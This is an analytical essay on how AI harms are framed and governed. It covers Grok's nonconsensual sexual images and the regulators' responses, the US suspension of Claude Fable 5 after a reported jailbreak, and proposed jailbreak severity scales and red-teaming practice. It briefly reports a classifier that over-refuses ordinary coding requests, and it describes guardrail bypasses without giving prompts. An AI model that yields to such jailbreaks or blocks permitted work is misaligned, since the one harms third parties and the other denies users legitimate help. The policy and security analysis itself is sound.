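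The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual risk reports, although it had built Grok into the network. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". Across the reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which doesn't protect a child whose photo an adult has altered.

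Regulators also need figures to judge whether moderation works. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted commitments from X on hate and terrorist content, a separate matter from Grok. X agreed to targets for how quickly it reviews reports, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. Some organisations had told Ofcom that they couldn't tell whether X had received or acted on their reports of several suspicious posts. Barton-Cooper had a similar experience when he reported a jailbreak to xAI. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first quarterly figures showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal content.

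Another common measure is prevalence, the share of all content, or of all views, that breaks a rule. Moderators estimate it by checking a random sample, which is essentially what the Center for Countering Digital Hate did from outside the company. Prevalence includes violations that nobody reported, and a company can compare it from month to month to see whether a new safeguard has helped. But the result depends heavily on how a violation is defined, as the gap between 41% and 65% shows.

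### What moderation captures

Moderation suits the Grok case partly because a woman who finds a fake sexual picture of herself can complain without knowing which model made it or whether anyone used a jailbreak. The harm also grew with the audience, since Grok replied in public, often beneath the woman's own post. Removing the picture quickly limits that part of the harm, although it can't undo what people have already seen or saved.

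Moderators can also look at a person's conduct over time. Someone who requests pictures of the same classmate every evening is harassing her, even if a reviewer who saw only one picture might allow it. A security team that fixed the weakness and closed the report would have no particular reason to look for this person.

The approach works much less well when people make the images elsewhere. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked the names of 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These numbers include members whose names only appeared in search results or on sites that advertise tools for making such images. They found manipulated images online of eight members, all women.

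Shultz and colleagues conclude that the EU's rules apply too late, depend on victims to find and report the images, and impose their strongest duties on large platforms although most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, whereas the EU's rules set no fixed deadline. But a removal deadline doesn't help if the victim never finds the image, or if its maker runs a downloaded model at home and sends the picture to a few friends. The researchers want regulators to judge success by prevention rather than the number of removals.

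Moderation also works poorly for rare, catastrophic answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and one of them is a workable procedure for growing a pathogen. The prevalence of violations is 0.0001%, which would be an excellent result for spam or insults. There is no victim yet to complain, and deleting the conversation doesn't delete any copy the user has made.

### What the regulators could investigate

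Ofcom could investigate Grok's pictures on X because people shared them there with other users. xAI also offered Grok as a separate service, and Ofcom said in its February update it was currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Online Safety Act broadly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act entirely if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

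If a chatbot produces pornography, the Act requires age checks to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI under that rule, but age checks do not protect the person in the picture. The Act could therefore require an illegal image to be removed from X but impose almost no duty when the same image appears in a private chat. The user who asked for the image could be committing a crime in both cases.

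Data protection law allowed a broader inquiry. In February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating both X and xAI over the development and deployment of Grok, including whether they had built safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. The regulator can thus ask about the model itself as well as the posts. California had also opened an inquiry, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

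The European Commission began its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had still not reached a decision in early December. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in its risk reports. If the Commission agrees, other large platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of theirs. Vergnolle thinks that if the investigation fails, it would raise doubts about the whole law, because the illegality of child sexual abuse material is much less contested than that of, say, disinformation.

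Ofcom's investigation was also still open. In October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and set aside, at least for now, the duties to protect children from harmful content. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography behind X's age checks, which X fixed immediately. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

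Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a service, but only while the service is still in breach. A company that changes its product after a scandal may therefore avoid being blocked. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's work on online safety, suggested a power to order interim action in urgent cases in a letter to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). The Grok case makes this suggestion attractive, because most of the damage happened within about two weeks, while the investigation has lasted almost 11 months. Griffiths wanted limits on the power. The censorship objection would be a good reason for them, because Ofcom would be acting before it had proved a breach.

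### A vulnerability or an unsafe product

In early January users often had no safeguard to defeat, so the word "vulnerability", meaning a weak point in a barrier, describes the episode poorly. Grok could have had such a weak point only after X introduced its measures in mid-January.

Security specialists sometimes use the word "vulnerability" for a missing protection, such as a database that anyone can open without a password, and one could apply it to Grok's missing safeguard. The two cases have different victims, however. An intrusion into the database wrongs its owner, whereas xAI's customers used an image generator that xAI had offered them, and intruded on the private lives of people who may never have used Grok.

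Calling this a product safety failure seems better, since safety covers foreseeable misuse and it was easy to foresee that some users of a public image editor would ask it to undress people. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit claim that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle argues that the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. These are allegations and one scholar's interpretation, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the company's motives, because an unguarded tool that reliably produces illegal images is unsafe even if its developer was merely careless.

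This reply doesn't mean that the model alone has to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that with few exceptions we can't judge a model's safety without knowing how people use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may simply ask a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input. A model that refused to write such emails would also refuse a lot of ordinary office work. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters that check links and attachments.

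The Grok case supports much of this argument. The same image editor would have done less harm in a private app than it did as a public account that replied under women's photos. Deploying it that way was a product decision, which X could have reversed without retraining the model. Consent also depends on context the model usually lacks. A request to alter a beach photo looks the same whether it comes from the woman in the photo or from a stranger.

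But the argument is weaker for sexual images of children, where no consent could make the request legitimate. The model or a filter around it can refuse without knowing anything about the user, though it may have to guess the age of the person in the photo. Outside defences also need somebody to run them. An email provider has its own reasons to stop phishing, whereas the company that made Grok belonged to the same group as X, the platform that spread the images. Moderation on X could reduce the damage only after Grok had created an image it should not have.

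### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU responded by banning the tools themselves. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the agreement on the ban, reached in May, followed global outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act. It covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

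A developer can break the ban by offering a system intended for such material, as a typical nudification app is. It can also break the ban by offering a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Grok as it worked in early January would probably have met this second test for at least some of its images, since users could get them repeatedly by asking.

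The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, gives examples of suitable safeguards, including training-data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a procedure for reporting and removing content. These cover both model training and moderation, and the developer must also respond when people get around them. A jailbreak that reliably produced such images could therefore oblige a company to fix its safeguards, even though most bug bounties would not pay for it.

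Under this duty, developers need only consider foreseeable ways of circumventing their safeguards "without significant technical modification", which would probably exclude retraining a downloadable model to remove its refusals. Their corrective measures also need only be reasonable for the way they released the system, including as open source. The EU's code of practice does require safeguards to withstand retraining, but only for the most capable models and only against large-scale harms.

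The ban also covers only some of the images behind the January controversy. It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. "Put her in a bikini" would often be a lawful request under this definition, although a picture in transparent clothing might not be. The ban would therefore not have prevented all of the 3 million images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated. Legislators kept it narrow to protect freedom of expression. This makes the ban easier to defend against charges of censorship, but it leaves out much of what the women had complained about.

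Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A person who gets a nude image by accident doesn't break it, nor does someone who uses a poorly protected image generator for other work.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission also announced requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading. So the Commission is still using platform law to limit the distribution of tools that the AI Act prohibits. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done was "not nearly enough".

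Early enforcement was weak, with nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online in the EU on the day the ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received a combined total of more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but small sites abroad may ignore a fine that would worry X.

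Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced those it had. The older law may well have been enough for X, if Grok was part of the service whose risks X had to assess. But a small site that only sells fake nudes isn't a very large platform, so it doesn't have that duty. Authorities can enforce the ban against it if they can find the owner.

### Testing models for child abuse images

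In Britain it is an offence to possess sexual images of children even if a computer made them, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may commit a crime. This makes ordinary red teaming legally risky, even though nearly everyone agrees that such images are harmful. Developers can still remove such material from the training data and block requests for it, but they can't easily check how well this has worked.

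In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The Foundation finds abuse images online and helps to get them removed, so the proposal would let moderation specialists examine a model before its images spread. The work of the criminal misuse team at Britain's AI Security Institute already covered the use of AI to make such images.

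The preamble to the EU's new ban also allows red teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence for people who handle the material legitimately. A testing method that is lawful in one member state could therefore be legally risky in another.

The British proposal permitted testing but did not require it. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but argued that testing should be mandatory for developers, since a company that put little effort into safeguards would have little reason to test voluntarily.

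## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline because of a jailbreak. It took only about a day, moving much faster than Ofcom. The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, fearing that the model could help with cyber-attacks, and used export controls, the rules on what companies may send or share abroad.

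### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards were needed to keep the public from misusing the same underlying capabilities.

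Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had also raised the alarm by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the guardrails could be stripped away.

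Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1pm the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic kept them running. The formal directive arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10pm users had lost access.

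The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to point out the letter's effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

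The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the department privately impose a licence requirement on activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chip equipment to China, but never this broadly. The law is poorly suited to a jailbreak because it restricts people by nationality, not by what they do. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners.

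### Two accounts of how serious it was

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side in a post on X the next day. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) and other accounts, he wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon would almost certainly be serious. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of "safety", though the administration had removed that word from the name of its own institute a year earlier.

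Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its statement of 12 June, it said it had seen the technique reveal a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. The technique had also produced a demonstration of an exploit, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

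Officials had already heard and rejected a version of this argument on the Friday. According to Fortune (2026), they maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar set by Mythos.

Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what the researchers had got the model to produce, and the government looked at what else the failed safeguard had been blocking. Both can be right under Qi and colleagues' distinction between a broken guardrail and a harmful answer. Whether this was an emergency depended on whether the same method, taken further, would have given access to the abilities specific to Mythos. Anthropic says the method didn't do so, while the NSA's reported reply suggests that somebody could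 get that access. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's tests are public, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement.

On the narrower question of what the researchers had obtained, the outside evidence favours Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist who had criticised its confidentiality terms. Moussouris told Axios that the model had done what defenders need it to do, and according to The Decoder, she didn't consider the finding a jailbreak. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue. Anthropic chose Moussouris and ran the model comparison itself, but it named the models, so the government, which had the report, could have repeated the test.

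Anthropic's earlier publicity can't have helped its case. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the company had spent months warning about models of this class and now had to argue that existing models were just as capable. The positions are compatible, because the warnings were about the whole model and the defence was about a single bypass, but an official with a few hours to decide might have found them hard to reconcile.

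The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models, which led some people to speculate that the government was singling it out, though Sacks denied any connection.

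### The repair and its cost

Sacks had said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Nobody could promise to fix every jailbreak, so the company had to repair that one well enough to satisfy the government. In June Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt, Resilient Cyber reports. Britain's AI Security Institute had already built a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, according to CNAS, although Anthropic said no tester had found a universal one.

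Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. It says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The 99% figure comes from a fixed test of a known method, the kind of test that had overstated the strength of the defences Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied.

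The new classifier also refuses more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually large "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. It thought Amazon's technique had only got requests in this band past the classifiers. Resilient Cyber reports that asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026) describes the same thing happening to someone who had asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". These are anecdotes, and the second may have nothing to do with the new classifier, but defenders do lose working time to refusals. In its later documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at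 launch.

Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had at first judged the company's changes not good enough, which led to further fixes. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that was badly fixed. But the report of CAISI's praise comes from Anthropic itself. The praise is also awkward for the government, because if the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it's hard to see why the public had to go without the model for 18 days.

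On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the company no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, separate from its ordinary security bounty, where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels around the clock. The next company with a finding like Amazon's has an obvious place to report it, although it can still contact the Treasury instead.

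### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published the details shortly after Fable 5 returned. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores jailbreaks on four axes. 新智元 reported the maximum points listed below.

| Axis | What it measures | Points | What earns a high score |
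|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0–4 | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | 0–2 | One technique that works across many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | 0–2 | Success on a single prompt or after a try or two |
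| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0–2 | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain measures whether a jailbreak's output would help an expert hacker, while ease of weaponization measures how skilled the user has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if it produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

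The points add up to a total between 0 and 10, which the scale converts into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however well known or easy it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other findings.

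The second rule, which lets assessors raise a score but not lower it, is needed because adding up the points can rank jailbreaks in an odd order. A well-known trick that takes no effort and works on many tasks, but adds only a little capability, would get 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. A secret, laborious method that gives experts enormous help with one target would get 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Most people would worry more about the second, and the assessors can raise its score. The ban on lowering scores also makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result, although the developer still has plenty of discretion in awarding the points.

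The stop rule matters most for the events of June. If weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero. 新智元 concludes that it was, classes the finding as CJS-0 and says Fable 5 didn't need to go offline. On that reading, Anthropic helped write a rule under which the suspension of its own model was a mistake. That is a reason to examine the rule closely, but Anthropic didn't invent it for this case. Google's 2023 bounty criteria already excluded harmful uses that were possible with other tools, and CNAS proposed a similar test four days before Anthropic announced its framework.

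### Log4Shell at three levels

Anthropic illustrates why timing matters with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in late 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the flaw. 新智元 gives the resulting levels.

The first case is set in December 2021, when no other tool can find Log4Shell, and an ordinary user stumbles on the jailbreak. Its level is CJS-4. The second case has the same date and flaw, but the jailbreak takes a specialist with elaborate prompts, and the level is CJS-2. The lower level seems to reflect how hard the technique is to discover and use. 新智元 instead says that the specialist already knew enough to be dangerous, but that doesn't fit the draft, which assumes in both cases that nothing else could have found the flaw.

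In the third case, a user gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell. The flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each case, so a jailbreak's level is correct only for the date of the assessment. Someone who reassesses the same technique a few years later may correctly give it a lower level. The rule against lowering scores presumably applies only within a single assessment, because otherwise the third case would make no sense.

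Because the moving baseline includes other companies' AI models, one developer's weak safeguards can lower the scores of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each in July, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If assessors count the help these models give as "widely available", a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model scores nothing. That score accurately measures what the one jailbreak adds, but it gives developers little reason to be the first to strengthen their safeguards.

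### A security form for harm to other people

The scale looks like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as its precedent. CVSS scores software flaws from 0 to 10, in bands from none through low, medium and high to critical. IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?* reports that Log4Shell immediately received a 10. The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so it doesn't fall when scanners become able to detect it.

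The larger difference is that CVSS measures what an attacker can do to the vulnerable system, such as reading its data or shutting it down, whereas all four CJS axes concern help that the attacker will use against somebody else, such as a hospital or a power company. None of them measures damage to Claude or to Anthropic. Anthropic even excludes cases in which a user gets Claude to reveal its standing instructions, a textbook breach of confidentiality, because it publishes those instructions anyway.

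*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the damage itself, based on the worst action an AI agent took after a prompt injection. Its scale runs from level 0, where the agent refused or did only what its user wanted, to level 6, which covers chains of actions such as sending content to an outsider and then deleting the sent record. A program can work out the level from the agent's logs, but logs aren't enough to determine a jailbreak's level under CJS, because assessors have to know what attackers could have done without the jailbreak.

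The scale therefore has the form of a security score, but it measures something that would count as safety under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb. The mixture is reasonable because a security team needs to know which report to open first, and that depends on who might get hurt.

### The CNAS proposal

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published its own scheme on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS would also judge a jailbreak on four axes:

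- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent's extended work.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth has no direct counterpart in CJS, but it seems a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is little help to someone running a long intrusion. The CNAS scheme has no separate measure of the effort an attack takes, and it assigns no points. It covers any subject, including biological weapons, whereas CJS covers only cyber-attacks.

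The two proposals differ most over who should assess a reported attack. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry, assess the risk and authorise disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Under this process, the government would have checked for itself whether GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 had done, ideally before it sent the letter.

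CNAS also ties the response to the jailbreak's severity. A government could ask for a patch, require broader changes to the safeguards, allow only verified users to access the model or, at the extreme, end public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Anthropic has said it will start work on mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. But its draft doesn't specify what a government should do at each level, so two officials could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

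### Criticism and later use

Resilient Cyber considers the four criteria a solid foundation but worries that people will misuse the scale as they misused CVSS. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing software flaws largely by CVSS score, although research had found that using the score to choose which flaws to fix reduced risk about as well as choosing at random. The score doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or how important the affected machine is. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that accounts for such factors.

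According to the newsletter, CJS has the same gap because it ignores where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot poses a different risk from a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. This criticism is strongest when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent. It is weaker for content misuse, because a person who wants help with an attack can use the jailbreak on whichever version of the model suits them best, and the help is equally dangerous wherever it came from.

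Both Resilient Cyber and 新智元 object to who owns the scale. An international body with more than 500 members maintains CVSS, while the companies behind CJS sell the models it grades. Resilient Cyber would prefer to merge the work with an existing project at OWASP, the security standards group, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and admits the bias. Anthropic also has a representative there, so the developers would still be involved after a merger, but they would work alongside other people.

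As of late November 2026, Anthropic's page still called the draft early, and nothing had replaced it. But the company has evidently begun to think in the draft's terms. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", the name of the scale's top level. It had used the test of capability gain informally before the scale existed. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, in a case unrelated to Amazon's, the company answered that some of the outputs weren't from Fable 5 and that the rest offered no meaningful uplift, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

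### What the security label made possible

Officials could act quickly because they classed the jailbreak as a national security matter. They didn't have to show that anyone had been harmed, publish their evidence or formally hear the company's case, which are all things a regulator like Ofcom has to consider. The classification also brought in people who could test the claim. CAISI, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and several other agencies took part in the technical talks, and competing companies started work on a common scale.

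If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a day's delay could have mattered a great deal. But the government can act just as quickly and secretly when its fears are mistaken. Anthropic says the model had hundreds of millions of users, and all of them lost it, including defenders who were using it to repair software. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes the export controls as a blunt instrument used where the government needed a scalpel, and attributes this partly to a clash of personalities. Anthropic doesn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

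The export controls also affected other companies. Trump's order of 2 June had not authorised mandatory licensing, but a person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. By early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to the government every day. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

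Those promises, the new classifier and the severity scale all concern national security, mainly cyber-attacks. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although other classifiers may cover some of them. A jailbreak that reliably produced fraud scripts would have no CJS level.

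## What each name changes in testing, repair and priorities

If someone finds a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot write fraud scripts, the response depends a good deal on who receives the report.

In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, Stamos (2026) separates the fields by their main questions. People in trust and safety ask how others are misusing AI, and people in AI security ask how someone could hack it. Stamos lists jailbreaks under security and deepfake fraud under misuse, so jailbreaking a chatbot to prepare a fraud falls under both.

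The table compares the usual approach in each field. National security has its own column because the officials who use that label want to protect the public and the state, whereas a security team wants to protect the system.

| | AI safety | AI security | Trust and safety | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as failure** | The model gives harmful help | Someone gets past a safeguard | A user breaks the rules and the service doesn't act | The model could help with a grave attack or crime |
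| **Presumed cause** | The model's training or design | An attacker | A user, often a repeat offender | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states |
| **Usual test** | A fixed set of forbidden requests | An expert's search for a way through | A random sample of real use, plus complaints | Specialist tests of dangerous abilities, some of them secret |
| **Measure** | Share of harmful answers and of needless refusals | Time or money needed for a reliable bypass | Prevalence, speed of response, wrongful removals | Capability gain for an attacker |
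| **Usual repair** | More training or a different design | Blocking the technique and its variants | Removing content and closing accounts | Restricting access, prosecuting users |
| **Who is responsible** | The developer's safety team | The developer's security team | Moderators, and regulators such as Ofcom | Ministries, intelligence agencies, government institutes |
| **Harms likely to be neglected** | Rare failures that a determined attacker can find | Harm from plain requests | Rare, catastrophic answers and private use | Bias, harassment and other everyday harms |

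Real teams mix these approaches. For example, people outside security also expect adversaries. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes trust and safety as a contest between attackers, such as scammers and harassers, and defenders, including moderators, child safety hotlines and the police. But these attackers target other people, and they may never need to attack the model.

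### What "red-teaming" means

People in all of these fields call some of their testing "red-teaming", but they mean different things by it. The word comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s to assess the security of classified computer systems.

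In cybersecurity, the term "red team" now has a fairly settled meaning. A red team imitates a real attacker and tries to get into a particular network or building. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* calls the AI definition "fuzzier". To many people, an AI red team is a group that keeps prompting a model until it produces something it shouldn't.

A public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023 encouraged this narrower meaning. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, for example by getting them to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET wrote afterwards that treating red-teaming as prompting favours safety over security. Testers who only type prompts may never consider that someone could steal the model or corrupt its training data.

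People also disagree about whether a red team has to play an attacker. Most participants at a December 2024 CSET workshop thought it does, but CSET also recorded a minority view that the term now covers safety tests with no adversary. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, found a similar split. Testers at outsourcing firms described simulating an adversary to find technical risks. Other practitioners described looking for harmful content in advance, which one risk manager compared to proactive moderation.

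Microsoft's AI red team has moved from the first meaning towards the second. According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), the team started in 2019 by imitating state hackers and focused mainly on confidentiality, integrity and availability. When GPT-4 arrived, the team's attacks no longer worked, and it had to rethink both its job and its tools. It now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. The adversaries it imitates include a "teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users without special expertise found many of the most significant jailbreaks.

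Some researchers want to bring AI red-teaming back into cybersecurity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. The AI teams all attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. None of the cyber teams had exploited an AI component. Sinha and colleagues argue that one team should test both the model and the software around it, because a real attacker will take whichever route is easiest.

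They acknowledge an opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bounties. On this view, modelling AI testing on cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

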